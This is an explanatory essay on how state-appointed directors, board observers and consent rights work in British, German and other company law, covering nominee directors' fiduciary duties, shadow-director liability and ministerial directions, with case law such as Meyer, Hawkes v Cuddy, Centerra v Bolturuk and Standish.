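# Government-appointed directors and board observers in state-backed companies

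## How company boards work and what seats a state can hold

A state-appointed director is a full voting member of a company's board whom a government chooses, nominates or elects by a special right. A board observer has a right under a contract or a law to attend board meetings and receive the papers, but cannot vote. Some governments kept these positions when they privatised a state company. Others asked for them when they rescued a failing firm or bought into an industry they considered strategic. How much influence these positions give depends on company law, which differs greatly between Britain and Germany.

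### The company and its organs

A company is a legal person. It owns its buildings, computers and patents, signs contracts and goes to court in its own name. Shareholders own shares, which carry votes and a claim on profits. They do not own the company's property, and they cannot give orders to its staff. A government that buys a fifth of a company is in the same position as any other buyer: it has acquired votes, and no authority over a single employee. (Its powers as lawmaker and regulator are a separate matter.)

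A company is a legal person, but people have to make its decisions, and the law divides those decisions among them. Shareholders elect the directors at the general meeting, where they also vote on matters that the law or the articles of association reserve to them. The board of directors sets the company's direction and oversees the managers, who run the business from day to day under a chief executive. The articles of association, called by-laws in translations of German law, are the company's constitution and set out much of this division.

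*The Companies (Model Articles) Regulations 2008*, which contain standard articles for British companies, make the directors responsible for managing the business and let them use all the company's powers. The directors decide by majority and may delegate any of their powers to a committee or a single person, on whatever terms they think fit. Delegation matters to a government with a seat because executives take many decisions under delegated authority, and a director can vote only on what comes before the board.

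British shareholders keep a reserve power under the same articles. They can direct the directors to do something or refrain from it by passing a special resolution, which takes at least 75% of the votes. The resolution does not undo anything the directors did before it passed. German shareholders have less power. Under the Stock Corporation Act, the general meeting may decide a question of management only if the managers ask it to.

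### One board or two

In a one-tier system, a single board has both executive directors, who run the company, and non-executive directors, who do not. In a two-tier system, a management board of executives runs the company, and a separate supervisory board appoints and oversees them but does not run the company itself. The corporate governance factbook of the OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly wealthy states, compares 52 jurisdictions. Of these, 24 use the one-tier system, seven use the two-tier system, 18 let companies choose between them, and three have hybrids.

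Germany is the standard example of a two-tier system. The lorry maker Daimler Truck describes the powers of its management board, supervisory board and annual meeting as strictly separate, and German law supports that description. Nobody may sit permanently on both boards. The supervisory board can inspect the books but cannot take over the management. It appoints managers for up to five years and may dismiss them early only for grave cause, such as gross dereliction of duty, inability to manage the company or a vote of no confidence by the general meeting.

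A reserved matter is a decision that management cannot take without the consent of the board or of a named shareholder. German law requires every stock corporation to have some, so either the articles or the supervisory board must list types of transactions that need the board's approval. If the board refuses, the managers can ask the general meeting to override the refusal, which takes three quarters of the votes cast. A government's member on a German supervisory board therefore has a say over a product launch only if the list covers it, and even then has one vote among many. In larger companies, employees also elect part of the board, which further reduces the weight of that vote.

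The textbook account of boards can mislead where the state controls the company outright. According to the OECD's *Ownership and Governance of State-Owned Enterprises 2024* (2024), 60% of jurisdictions expect the boards of state-owned companies to appoint and dismiss the chief executive. In the rest, a ministry or the office of the head of government tends to keep that power. An earlier OECD survey, *Professionalising Boards of Directors of State-Owned Enterprises* (2018), describes the board as an intermediary between the state as shareholder and the managers, and finds that direct ministerial appointments and informal instructions leave some boards too weak for this role. In such companies, a minister's informal requests may have more influence than the director the minister appointed. A state with a minority stake in a private company lacks this informal control and must rely on its formal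 rights.

### Routes to a seat

Directors usually join a board by election. Under the British model articles, shareholders appoint directors by ordinary resolution, which the legal publisher LexisNexis defines as a simple majority (over 50%). The existing directors can also appoint a director. Where each seat is filled by a separate majority vote, holders of 51% of the votes can fill every seat. A state with a smaller stake needs the support of other shareholders to get its candidate elected, unless the board appoints the candidate.

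German law allows a company's articles to give a particular shareholder, or the holder of particular registered shares, the right to appoint members of the supervisory board without an election. Together, these rights can cover at most one third of the shareholders' seats.

Shareholders can also allocate board seats by contract, typically by promising in a shareholders' agreement to vote for one another's candidates. The promise binds only those who signed. In a German stock corporation, this is weaker than a right to appoint a member directly, which only the articles can create.

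A legislature can give the state board seats by statute without shareholders' approval, as France has done. Shareholders cannot then vote to remove those seats at a general meeting.

The remaining route is a rescue, in which a government lends to a company in distress, or buys new shares in it, on the condition that it gets a board seat. The government gets the seat only after the shareholders elect its candidate, the board appoints them, or the company changes its articles.

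The routes also differ in how secure the seat is. Under the British *Companies Act 2006*, shareholders can remove any director by ordinary resolution at a meeting, despite any agreement between the company and the director. The director can send shareholders a written defence, speak at the meeting and still claim any compensation due for losing the post, but none of this prevents the removal. Companies can soften the rule by giving certain shares extra votes. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, uses the example of three votes per share instead of one. In a company with 100 shares, that would not protect a 20% shareholder's director, because the shareholder would have 60 votes against 80 if everyone voted. Four votes per share would be enough, because the vote would tie at 80 each and a tied resolution fails.

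German law gives a delegated member more protection from removal than an elected member, whom the general meeting can remove with three quarters of the votes cast. The shareholder that sent a delegated member can recall and replace them at any time. The general meeting can remove them only if the conditions for the delegation right have lapsed. Otherwise, a court must find grave cause.

### Directors, independent directors and observers

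People often use "the government's director" for two positions. One is the state-appointed director, who may well be a serving official. The OECD reports that most jurisdictions let career civil servants sit on the boards of state-owned companies, and that 12 of 48 do not ban elected politicians from doing so. A state-appointed director has the same vote as every other director and, once on the board, owes loyalty to the company.

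A state can also propose an independent director. Under the OECD's 2024 guidelines, independent directors must have no conflicting ties to the company, its managers, its major shareholders or the state, which rules out civil servants, public officials and elected politicians. A government can propose a retired engineer who meets that test, which puts a competent person on the board but gives the government no particular claim on how that person votes. National definitions are looser than the OECD's, so a director labelled independent may not meet its test. Of 41 jurisdictions, only Finland and Greece applied a definition matching an older OECD benchmark to all their state-owned companies.

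An observer has only the rights granted by contract or statute. The role fits poorly in a German stock corporation because, as a rule, only members of the management and supervisory boards may attend supervisory board meetings. Experts and people with information to give may join for individual agenda items, but not as permanent attendees. A special statute could create a permanent observer seat.

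Instead of a board seat, a government can ask for a consent right, which means the company needs its approval for a list of reserved matters. These might include selling the company, moving it abroad or closing a plant. The right doesn't depend on the size of the shareholding, so a holder of 1% with a consent right can block decisions that a holder of 40% without one can't. It does depend on careful drafting, because any decision missing from the list can go ahead without the government's approval. If the right is only in the company's articles, shareholders can also remove it with a 75% vote, unless it is attached to a separate class of shares or backed by a contract.

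The four forms of holding compare as follows.

| Form of holding | Vote | Papers | Power to block | Power to remove managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-appointed director | One, on the board | Board papers | None alone | One vote in the board's decision |
| Board observer | None | Board papers, as far as the contract or law grants them | None | None |
| Shareholder without a seat | At the general meeting, by number of shares | What the law gives all shareholders | Only resolutions that need 75%, with more than 25% of votes cast | Indirect, through the election and removal of directors |
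| Holder of a consent right | A yes or no on listed matters | Whatever the agreement provides | Full, within the list | Only if the list covers their appointment or dismissal |

Shareholders have less access to information than many people expect. Under the British model articles, owning shares in a company does not by itself entitle anyone to inspect its records. The law, the directors or an ordinary resolution must allow it.

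### What a fifth of the shares can do

If a state owns 20% of a company's shares and has appointed one director to its ten-member, one-tier board, it has a fifth of the votes at the general meeting but a tenth of the votes on the board. The law does not require these proportions to match. They would be closer under cumulative voting, which some companies use and which lets shareholders concentrate all their votes on a few candidates. With ten seats open at once, any shareholder with more than two elevenths of the votes (about 18.2%) can secure two seats. Under ordinary majority voting, which 42 of the 52 jurisdictions in the OECD factbook require for board elections, the holders of the other 80% can fill all ten.

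If management proposes something that the state's director thinks is dangerous, and all ten directors vote, the proposal needs six votes for a majority. The state's director can affect the result only when the other nine split five to four in favour, and voting against the proposal then produces a tie. Under the British model articles, the chair has a casting vote in a tie, so the state's director wins only if the chair also opposes the proposal. The director can't block the vote by staying away either, because the quorum under those articles is two unless the directors set a higher number.

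The state does somewhat better at the general meeting. Changing the articles or reducing the share capital requires a special resolution, which needs 75% of the votes actually cast, according to *What is a Special Resolution in England and Wales?*, a guide by the law firm LegalVision. If every shareholder votes, the state loses by 80 to 20, but turnout is rarely complete. The other shareholders need three votes for each one of the state's, so they must cast at least 60 of their 80 percentage points. If they cast only 59, they have 59 votes out of 79, or 74.7%, and the resolution fails. When a private company votes in writing, the 75% is measured against all eligible votes, so the others need 75 of their 80 points. A holder of more than 25% can block a special resolution whatever the turnout.

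A blocking minority protects the company's constitution and capital. A company normally needs no special resolution to release a product, set the pace of a research programme or shut down an unsafe plant, so a blocking minority cannot stop these decisions. To stop one, the state needs a consent right that specifically covers it, or enough allies on the board.

One clear advantage of a seat over shares alone is speed. Any director of a British company with the model articles can call a board meeting, and the articles set no minimum notice period. A member of a German supervisory board can demand a meeting, which must take place within two weeks of the summons, and can summon the board personally if the chair does not comply. Shareholders wait longer. In Germany, holders of 5% can demand a general meeting, but they must have owned their shares for at least 90 days, and the company must give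 at least 30 days' notice. Half of the jurisdictions in the OECD factbook require the meeting to be held within a set period after the request, with limits ranging from 31 to 90 days. Such a delay is tolerable in a dispute over dividends, but a meeting that late is of little use if the danger is a reactor or an AI system that the company plans to release next week.

Speed helps only if the director knows something is wrong, is free to tell the government and can win enough board votes to act. Does a seat let a government both learn of a danger in time and stop it?

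## The duty a state-appointed director owes to the company

A state-appointed director has to vote for what is good for the company, even when the government that chose them wants something else. This is a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally for the company and not for another interest. A nominee director is one whom a single shareholder or outside party has put on the board. In British company law, a government's nominee starts with the same duties as a bank's or a founder's. How much the rule restrains a government depends on what counts as good for the company and on whether anyone can prove that the director had a different aim.

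### The rule in British law

Section 172 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires directors to act in the way they consider, in good faith, most likely to promote the success of the company for the benefit of its shareholders as a whole. They must have regard to the long-term consequences of a decision, employees, suppliers and customers, the community and the environment, the company's reputation, and fairness between shareholders. A government-appointed director can cite any of these factors when arguing for a decision, but the aim remains the company's success. *Guidance on Directors' Duties* (2018), published by GC100, an association of senior lawyers at large British companies, presents them as factors that affect how well the company does.

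Section 173 requires directors to exercise independent judgment. According to the *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes*, the official commentary, directors must not subordinate their powers to the will of others unless the company's constitution authorises it. A director who votes for a proposal only because a minister said to can therefore breach section 173, even if the proposal was right for the company.

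Section 175 requires directors to avoid situations in which their interests conflict, or might conflict, with the company's. It also covers conflicts between two duties. An official who works for a ministry and sits on the board of a company the ministry regulates is likely to have such a conflict. The other directors can authorise the situation, but the official's own vote doesn't count. In a private company they can do this unless the constitution prevents it, but in a public company only if the constitution expressly allows it. A government negotiating for a seat on a public company's board therefore has reason to check the articles first.

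Contracts between the company and the state fall under section 177 instead. A director with a direct or indirect interest in a proposed contract must declare it to the other directors before the company signs. An official serving as a director can usually keep a government salary, because section 176 bans benefits from third parties but exempts payments from whoever supplies the director's services to the company.

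### What the courts have held about nominees

Under the Act, courts must interpret these duties in line with the older case law. In a 2008 judgment, Mr Justice Warren described the old duty to act in the company's best interests as "the same thing" as section 172 (summarised on the legal blog Corporate Law and Governance, 2008). The older cases on nominees are therefore still relevant.

The best-known case is *Scottish Co-operative Wholesale Society v Meyer* (1959). As Austin (1995) recounts in *Representatives and Fiduciary Responsibilities*, the society formed a subsidiary to make rayon and appointed two outside shareholders as its joint managing directors. The society held 4,000 shares to their 3,900 and chose three of the five directors. After failing to buy the two men out, it began moving the subsidiary's business into a department of its own, and its three nominees helped. The House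 of Lords ruled for the two men. Lord Denning said that nominees could serve both companies while the companies' interests agreed, but that these three had wrongly put the society first once those interests diverged. He faulted them for doing nothing to defend the subsidiary. On that view, a government's director could act wrongly just by keeping quiet while a ministry moved the company's business to a state-owned rival.

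*Meyer* is weaker authority on nominees' duties than its fame suggests because, as Koh (2007) points out in *The Nominee Director's Tangled Lot*, nobody in the case was suing the directors for breach of duty. The minority shareholders had petitioned for an order that the society buy their shares, arguing that it was running the company oppressively, and the nominees' conduct was evidence of that. Even so, Singapore's Court of Appeal later cited Lord Denning when it treated it as settled law that nominees owe the same responsibility as other directors.

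In *Boulting v ACTAT*, an early 1960s case involving a film and television union, Lord Denning used the nominee director as an illustration, though this case did not depend on a nominee's conduct either. He saw nothing wrong with appointing nominees so long as they remained free to use their best judgment for the company. He also said that nobody with fiduciary duties could lawfully agree to follow someone else's instructions in carrying them out, so a director's promise to vote as a minister directs would have no legal force. The two other judges seemed more flexible. As Koh reads them, they accepted that the company can relax the rule because the rule exists to protect it.

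The Court of Appeal considered the duties of nominee directors in *Hawkes v Cuddy* (2009), a dispute between two Welsh businessmen over a rugby venture. Hawkes claimed that he had been treated unfairly as a shareholder. According to Maitland Chambers' *In the matter of Neath Rugby Ltd v Neath-Swansea Ospreys Ltd* (2009), the court held that nomination by a shareholder does not in itself give a director any duty to that shareholder. The law firm Cripps, in *Nominee directors you can nominate but not dominate*, reports that the court also allowed nominees to take their nominator's interests into account, provided that they genuinely consider their decisions to be in the company's best interests.

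Appointing a director therefore does not by itself create a duty to the government. The director could still owe it a duty for another reason, most obviously because they are a civil servant. Mr Justice Thomas, a New Zealand judge whom Koh quotes, thought courts understated how loyal directors are to an appointing body that also employs them, because they usually arrive with a clear mandate to protect it.

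### A director who helped a state take a mine

In *Centerra Gold v Bolturuk*, a state's nominee did much more than cast a partisan vote. Centerra, a Canadian company, owned the Kumtor gold mine in the Kyrgyz Republic. BNN Bloomberg's *Centerra launches lawsuit against former director named Kumtor gold mine manager* reported that Kyrgyzaltyn, a state-owned company, held 26% of Centerra's shares and had nominated Tengiz Bolturuk to the board. In 2021, about five months after his nomination, the government seized the mine over a weekend. Bolturuk resigned from the board on the Monday, and within two days the government had announced that he would run the mine.

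Centerra sued Bolturuk in Ontario. According to Mining Weekly's *Centerra goes after ex-board member*, it alleged that he had discussed the planned seizure with the government while still a director, and it asked the court to keep him out of the mine's management. Transnational Dispute Management's *Centerra Gold Inc v Bolturuk* (2022) dates the judgment to 15 February 2022. Solway (2022), in *Court Decision Highlights "Nominee" Director Issues*, writes that Bolturuk led the takeover and that the judge found his breaches the most egregious the judge had ever seen.

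Solway draws several rules from the case. Nominees must disclose conflicts and cannot vote on the matters concerned. They cannot take the company's business opportunities for the shareholder that nominated them, and resigning does not necessarily free them from that restriction. British law is similar, because section 175 still covers opportunities and information that a former director learned of while in office.

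Bolturuk owed the company this duty, but the state that appointed him did not. Solway notes that in Canada, shareholders ordinarily owe their company no fiduciary duty and may act in their own interest. Shareholders' agreements therefore commonly give investors consent rights, according to Solway. For a government that wants to protect a national interest, a consent right is safer than appointing a director, because the government can use the right openly for its own reasons, while a director must justify every vote by the company's interests.

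### Ways to relax the duty

Some companies and legal systems give nominees more freedom. British law allows a company's constitution, or an agreement the company has made, to restrict its directors' discretion. RPC's *Oscars 2026* (2026), a law firm's series on directors' duties, gives the example of a provision that lets nominees follow their appointor's instructions. As the Act is worded, however, this exception applies only to the duty of independent judgment in section 173, so the director must still believe in good faith that the vote promotes the company's success.

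A company can also change what success means. Under section 172(2), if its purposes include something other than benefiting its shareholders, directors must pursue those purposes too. A state that persuaded a company to write regional employment or public safety into its constitution would give every director a duty to consider it, whoever appointed them. (American public benefit corporations rest on a related idea.)

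Much of the conflict disappears when the state owns all the shares, because "the shareholders as a whole" then means the state, and no other shareholder can complain of unequal treatment. But the interests of the company's creditors may still differ from the state's. In *Charterbridge*, an English case that Koh discusses, the judge observed that directors may not sacrifice one company in a group for the others, and that the reason is clear when that company has its own creditors.

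Australian courts went further in the 1960s. In *Levin v Clark* (1962), the buyer of most of a company's shares had mortgaged them to the seller as security for the price. Two directors stayed on to protect the seller, and took control when the buyer defaulted. Mr Justice Jacobs found that they had acted primarily for the seller, but held that they were allowed to because the shareholders had agreed to narrow the directors' duty to the company. The buyer and the two directors were the only shareholders. A state could get such an agreement in a joint venture, but could hardly get one in a listed company with thousands of shareholders.

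The same judge took a broader view in *Re Broadcasting Station 2GB* (1964), where there was no such agreement. The Fairfax newspaper group had gained control of about 60% of the votes in a Sydney radio company and added four nominees to its board. They followed the group's wishes without much analysis of their own. Jacobs found nothing improper in this, since nothing showed that they doubted that Fairfax's interests and the company's were the same. An Australian law-reform body, in the Companies and Securities Law Review Committee's *Nominee Directors and Alternate Directors* (1987), concluded that on this approach nominees breach their duty only if they knowingly sacrifice the company's interests to their appointor's. Deference had a price for Fairfax, however. Because the directors had left the decisions to the group, the judge held that the group itself had to act in what it believed were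 the company's interests. (Separate rules on shadow directors can also reach whoever gives the instructions.)

Another New South Wales judge was much stricter about public bodies. In *Bennetts v Board of Fire Commissioners* (1967), a member elected by the firemen refused to promise that he would keep the board's legal advice from their union. Mr Justice Street held that a member of a statutory board must put the board first whenever its interests conflict with those of the group that elected the member. He did not mention the two earlier decisions. A government's appointees to a public authority may therefore have different duties from its appointees to a trading company.

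In the Canadian province of Alberta, a statute allows directors elected or appointed by the holders of a class of shares, or by creditors or employees, to give "special, but not exclusive, consideration" to the interests of those who chose them. To use this rule, a state shareholder would want its own class of shares with the right to elect a director. Canada's federal company law has no equivalent. Solway explains that directors cannot contract out of their duties under the federal law unless a unanimous shareholders' agreement transfers those duties to the shareholders.

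Chinese law may give state interests more weight. The Company Law that took effect in July 2024 requires directors to be loyal to the company and to exercise care in its best interests. It also requires companies to consider "social public interests". In *Reconciling Dual Loyalties*, Hines (2024) thinks Chinese courts would probably read that phrase to include the state's interests. He argues that shareholders' instructions and a company's articles could also bring state interests into the duty. Even on this reading, a director who gravely harmed the company for the state's benefit would be in breach. His argument is plausible for companies the state controls, but he found no Chinese ruling on what "best interests" means in the new law, and in a case about an ordinary company, a court had told directors to put the company above any third party.

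Unlike other investors, a government can also change directors' duties through legislation. In 2008 and 2009, British orders modified the sections of the Companies Act on directors' duties when dealing with failing lenders, including Northern Rock and Bradford & Bingley.

### Keeping a loss-making plant open

Suppose a state owns 20% of a British manufacturer and has appointed one of its directors. One of the company's plants loses £10 million a year. Managers propose closing it, which would cost £40 million in redundancy pay and clean-up. The state wants the plant to stay open because it is the largest employer in a poor region.

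The director may vote against closure if they honestly believe a new product will make the plant profitable in two years. Keeping it open until then would cost £20 million, half the cost of closing it. Under *Hawkes v Cuddy*, this is acceptable even if the director welcomes the saved jobs and looked harder for a business case because of them, as long as they genuinely consider the decision best for the company. The director may also argue that closure would provoke strikes at other plants or damage the company's name with customers, since section 172 mentions both employees and reputation.

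Now suppose that nobody expects the plant to recover. Delay only postpones the £40 million and adds £10 million a year. If the director accepts these figures, sees no other benefit to the company and votes to keep the plant open because the region needs the jobs, the vote breaches section 172. If the director votes that way because the ministry ordered it, the vote also breaches section 173. The director's position is worse if the company is close to failure, because creditors' interests may then come first. Directors who should know that insolvent liquidation is unavoidable may have to pay towards creditors' losses themselves unless they do all they reasonably can to limit those losses.

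The government can give the company a commercial reason to keep the plant open. If it offers a subsidy of £12 million a year, the plant earns the company £2 million a year, and the state's director can support the offer on ordinary commercial grounds after declaring any interest in the deal. Pressure can have a similar effect. If the ministry buys a third of the company's output and seems likely to take its orders elsewhere, closure may cost more than it saves, and the director can tell the board so. Hines quotes the Australian legal scholar Paul Finn, who wrote that keeping a company prosperous can require directors to "please and to appease" outsiders. A state can therefore get the result it wants without any breach by its director, but it does so as a customer or funder and does not need a board seat to do it.

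A vote to hold back a dangerous product, whether a reactor design or an AI model, is easier to justify under section 172 than a vote to save regional jobs. An accident can destroy a company's reputation, and the Act mentions the community and the environment. The case is weaker when most of the harm would fall on outsiders and the company expects to profit anyway. A director who wants a delay for the public's sake then has to show why it is also good for the company, or point to a wider purpose in its constitution.

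### How often courts enforce the duty

A director who votes to keep a plant open for a ministry's sake is unlikely to end up in court. The *Explanatory Notes* state that what promotes a company's success is a matter for the director's good-faith judgment, and that courts do not decide questions of business strategy. A claimant has to show what the director really believed, which is difficult when the minutes record a respectable argument about future demand. Jacobs said in the *2GB* case that a court should not lightly conclude that nominees would act against what they saw as the company's interests.

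Directors owe the duty to the company, so the board normally decides whether to sue, and directors who voted the same way as the state's director have little reason to do so. If the state's director was outvoted, the company will struggle to show any loss. Minority shareholders have their own remedies, as in *Meyer*, but they must prove unfair treatment, and one mistaken vote about a plant would rarely be enough.

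The nominees whose conduct judges condemned had done something more visible. Those in *Meyer* helped strip a company of its business, though nobody sued them for breach of duty, and Bolturuk helped a government take a mine. Koh describes a Singapore case, *Jenton*, in which an investor's nominee sent the investor part of the money from a subsidiary's sale of its business, although the investor had no valid legal right to it. The Court of Appeal held him liable because he had consciously preferred the investor's interests. A state's director who used the position to get a rescue loan repaid early could face a similar claim.

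Austin, writing as a practising lawyer, suspected that directors seldom have to break one duty to keep another. He thought the rule mattered more in ordinary meetings, where directors' behaviour depends on whether they believe they are there to represent someone or to judge for themselves. This seems right, and it limits what the objection proves. A cautious official who has taken legal advice will often refuse an improper request without any threat of a lawsuit, especially if the request is in writing. A government therefore should not count on its director's vote when its wishes would clearly harm the company.

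When a decision could reasonably go either way, the duty does little to stop a director from favouring the government, because the director can still give an honest business reason for the choice. The government may not need to ask for this treatment. The Australian committee noted that nominees often keep their seats only as long as they do what their appointors want, and it found the law on such unspoken understandings far from clear.

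## Government instructions, shadow directors and personal liability

If a ministry writes to an official it has appointed as a company director and orders a vote against a product launch, the director still owes loyalty to the company and would breach that duty by simply obeying. The letter also creates a risk for the ministry, because British law can treat an outsider who directs a board as a shadow director, with some of a director's duties and liabilities. If the vote turns out badly, the company or its liquidator may sue the appointed director personally.

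### When a government becomes a shadow director

Under section 251 of the Companies Act 2006, a shadow director is a person whose directions or instructions the company's directors are "accustomed to act" on. This requires a pattern of compliance by the directors, so a single letter or one obedient director is not enough. According to Mondaq's *Spotlight on the Shadows*, Australian courts require a governing majority of the board, but not every member, to follow the outsider. If English courts take the same view, a ministry with one director on a ten-member board could dictate every vote that director casts without becoming a shadow director. The risk arises when the other directors also follow the ministry's instructions, or when the state has appointed most of the directors.

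Appointing directors carries little risk in itself. In *Kuwait Asia Bank v National Mutual Life Nominees* (1990), the Privy Council in London heard an appeal from New Zealand about a failed company to which a shareholder had appointed two directors. A trustee for the company's depositors sued the directors and the shareholder for negligence. According to the case summary on lawreports.nz, the questions for the court included whether the shareholder was responsible for its appointees' negligence and whether they were its agents. Lawyers usually cite the case for the rule that appointing directors does not by itself make a shareholder liable for what they do. The law firm Conyers notes that the Privy Council also expected nominees to ignore their appointor's wishes, which is stricter than the later English ruling in *Hawkes v Cuddy*. If directors are supposed to ignore the shareholder, there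 is little reason to blame the shareholder for their mistakes, but that argument is weaker when a government gives them orders.

Witney, in *Duties owed by shadow directors*, also thinks it is quite hard to become a shadow director, since it is not enough that directors seek an outsider's advice.

The Court of Appeal made it easier to establish that someone is a shadow director in *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverell* (2000). The trial judge, quoted in Vistra's *The Deverell case*, had looked for a board that does what it is told and exercises "no or at least no substantial independent judgement". Lord Justice Morritt held that this test was too strict. In his view, the law was meant to identify people with real influence over at least some of a company's affairs. Directors who think carefully before complying can still be "accustomed to act" on someone's instructions, and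 non-professional advice can count as an instruction. A court decides objectively whether a message was an instruction, often from the message itself and what happened next, and the parties' label is only one factor. A ministry's order can therefore count as an instruction even if it is labelled "guidance".

### The exceptions for ministers

Section 251 of the *Companies Act 2006* originally exempted only professional advice. The *Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015* added two exceptions that matter to governments, and also added them to insolvency and director disqualification law.

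One exception protects anyone exercising a function under legislation, and covers "instructions, a direction, guidance or advice". The other protects a Minister of the Crown acting as a minister, but covers only "guidance or advice". The omission of instructions and directions looks deliberate, because the line directly above includes them. The ministerial exception therefore covers a minister who tells a board that the government would prefer a delay and explains why, but not one who orders the delay without statutory authority. If the board regularly obeys such orders, the minister may be a shadow director.

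It will sometimes be hard to tell whether a message is advice or an instruction. Morritt observed in *Deverell* that directions, instructions and advice all share an element of guidance. A board may reasonably take a minister's preference as an order when that minister will decide on the company's next loan. The exception also names only ministers, which leaves some doubt about whether it covers a civil servant who writes on their own initiative, and more doubt about whether it covers a state-owned investment company that gives the same advice.

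Parliament had already dealt with some state companies individually. Under the Coal Industry Act 1994, the Treasury and ministers do not count as shadow directors, for the purposes of the Companies Acts, of certain wholly Crown-owned companies chosen to take over parts of the state coal corporation. The Postal Services Act 2000 gives the Treasury and the Secretary of State a narrower exemption, which covers only listed provisions on matters such as loans and large property deals. Parliament would probably not have enacted these exemptions if ministers could never be shadow directors.

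A state that holds its shares through a company has another defence. Under section 251, a parent company is not a shadow director of its subsidiary merely because the subsidiary's directors usually follow its instructions. This exception applies to directors' general duties and some rules on transactions, but not to claims under insolvency law. It also does not protect a minority shareholder, because the company it has invested in is not its subsidiary.

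### Pressure from lenders and observers

Governments often influence companies through money, without giving orders. *Buzzle v Apple* is the leading Australian case on that kind of pressure. As the law firm William Fry recounts in *Shadow Directors* (2012), six retailers of Apple products merged in 2000 to form Buzzle. Apple advised on the structure of the merger and on financial systems, supplied stock on credit and took a charge over Buzzle's assets. By November Buzzle was insolvent, but it kept trading.

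Apple appointed receivers the following March. Buzzle's liquidators later argued that Apple and its finance director, James Likidis, had been shadow directors and were liable for the insolvent trading, according to Lavan's *The dangers of lurking in the shadows*. The liquidators lost at trial and again on appeal in 2011. Bright Law's *Buzzle shadow director appeal dismissed* reports the appeal court's view that a lender has a genuine interest in giving advice, and does not become a shadow director merely because the board tends to take that advice to avoid angering it. Mondaq's *Not buzzing at shadows* interprets the ruling to mean that directors who comply because they judge it best for the company have made the decision themselves.

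That reasoning helps a government that attaches conditions to a rescue loan, but the government should be more cautious about relying on it in England. After *Deverell*, the directors' considered decision to follow an instruction can still count against the person who gave it.

An English case about a board observer is closer to the position of a government with a board seat. In *Standish v The Royal Bank of Scotland* (2019), the bank had moved a struggling bowling company, Bowlplex, into its restructuring group. A subsidiary of the bank then took 35% of the shares and the right to appoint a chairman and send an observer to board meetings. The shareholders alleged that the observer, Kamildeep Sondhi, went well beyond observing by demanding agendas in advance and adding items to them, insisting on a particular chairman, and later telling that chairman to dismiss the managing director. After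 a second restructuring, the subsidiary held 60%. The shareholders claimed about £17.7 million for the value they said they had lost.

These allegations never went to trial. The bank accepted, for the purposes of the hearing only, that they were enough to make Sondhi a shadow director. The claim still failed, because the shareholders had not alleged that any of his instructions caused the restructuring they complained about. They argued that the company had no choice but to accept the bank's terms, and Mr Justice Trower thought this was inconsistent with a claim that the board had acted on an order.

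Under this approach, a government observer who only asks questions and reports back faces little risk of liability. The risk is considerably higher if the observer starts choosing the company's executives, and having no vote on the board does not protect them. Governments also benefit from the distinction between pressure and instruction, because a state that can withhold a loan or a contract can usually get what it wants without giving instructions.

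### Officials who act as directors

An outsider can also become a de facto director, someone who acts as a director without a valid appointment. Mr Justice Millett, quoted by the Supreme Court in *Holland v The Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs* (2010), described a de facto director as a person who claims to be a director and does things only a director can properly do. A shadow director differs mainly in denying being a director and sheltering behind the board. In another passage quoted in *Holland*, Mr Justice Jacob suggested considering several factors together, including whether the person used the title, had proper information and made major decisions.

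Michael Holland and his wife ran a business that handled tax and administration for contractors through 42 companies. The sole director of all 42 was another company. Holland was a director of that company and made the decisions. The 42 companies paid dividends without setting aside enough for corporation tax, and when they collapsed they owed the tax authority about £3.5 million. The tax authority asked the court to make Holland pay compensation as a de facto director of all 42.

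The Supreme Court refused by three votes to two. According to its summary, Lord Hope considered that everything Holland did fell within his role as a director of the corporate director, so the law attributed his acts to that role. Lord Walker, dissenting, called this "the most arid formalism". He thought a person who takes all of a company's important decisions and sees that they are carried out is acting as its director.

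The majority's view in Holland would help an official who sits on the board of a state holding company when the holding company is itself a director of the business. The exact arrangement in Holland is no longer possible, because every British company now needs at least one human director. An official who runs a company without a seat on a corporate director's board could not use the same defence.

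### What follows from the status

In *Standish*, Mr Justice Trower held that a shadow director, unlike an ordinary one, owes duties only in relation to the instructions it gives. A ministry that dictates a company's safety policy could owe duties about that policy, but not about the sale of an unrelated factory. In an earlier case, *Vivendi v Richards*, Mr Justice Newey thought that someone who instructs a board can reasonably be expected to put the company's interests above their own. On that view, the ministry would be under the same restriction as its director on the matters covered by its instructions, even though it presumably gave them to avoid that restriction. The Court of Appeal has since suggested that *Vivendi* is not settled law.

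If the company becomes insolvent, a liquidator can also sue a shadow director for wrongful trading, on the ground that the company kept trading when it should have stopped. There is a quicker procedure for recovering misused money or compensation for breach of duty. *Holland* confirms that it applies to company officers, including de facto directors, but not to shadow directors.

Courts can disqualify shadow directors from managing companies. In *Re Mea Corporation Ltd*, as summarised by Maitland Chambers, the defendants controlled how three companies used their income and paid their trade creditors. The judge found that this made them directors or shadow directors, and that their conduct made them unfit. Disqualification means little to a ministry but could matter a great deal to an individual who gave the orders.

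A person behind the instructions can also be liable without being a shadow director. In *Central Bank of Ecuador v Conticorp* (2015), an appeal from the Bahamas, a nominee director, Taylor, had an investment company, IAMF, enter into transactions that proved worthless. The Privy Council found that IAMF acted only on the instructions of Conticorp and others, according to CMS's *Lessons for nominee directors and their appointing shareholders*. The compliance firm Comsure reports that the court held those behind the instructions liable for US$191 million because they had dishonestly procured and assisted Taylor's breaches of duty. This ground requires dishonesty, so a minister who openly asks for a factory to stay open is in a very different position from one who helps to strip a company of its assets.

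### Orders under a statute

A government that expects to give a company orders can ask the legislature for a statutory power to direct it. The Act can specify who may give directions and on what subjects, and can require the minister to put each direction in writing and publish it. The exception for statutory functions then applies, so the minister does not become a shadow director merely because the board obeys.

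The directors are better off too, because if the Act obliges the company to comply, they no longer have to persuade themselves that the minister's wish makes commercial sense. Anyone who thinks the minister has exceeded the power can ask a court to review the direction, and other shareholders know who made the decision.

Such a direction is much more effective at stopping a dangerous product than a private letter to one director, because it binds the company, while the letter influences at most one vote. It does require legislation, probably well before the emergency. The minister also has to defend the decision in public, which some ministers would see as a reason to prefer the letter.

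### The official's own liability

A civil servant on a company board faces the same claims as any other director. UK Government Investments (UKGI), the state-owned body that manages many of the British government's shareholdings, explains this to its non-executive directors in its *Shareholder NED Induction Pack* (2023) and reminds them not to vote simply as instructed.

These directors are also bound by the Civil Service Code, which forbids them to frustrate government policy. If a minister clearly wants an outcome that conflicts with the company's proposal, UKGI advises that the director may have to resign or withdraw from the decision. A minister who insists can therefore lose the government's vote, even when that vote would have produced a tie.

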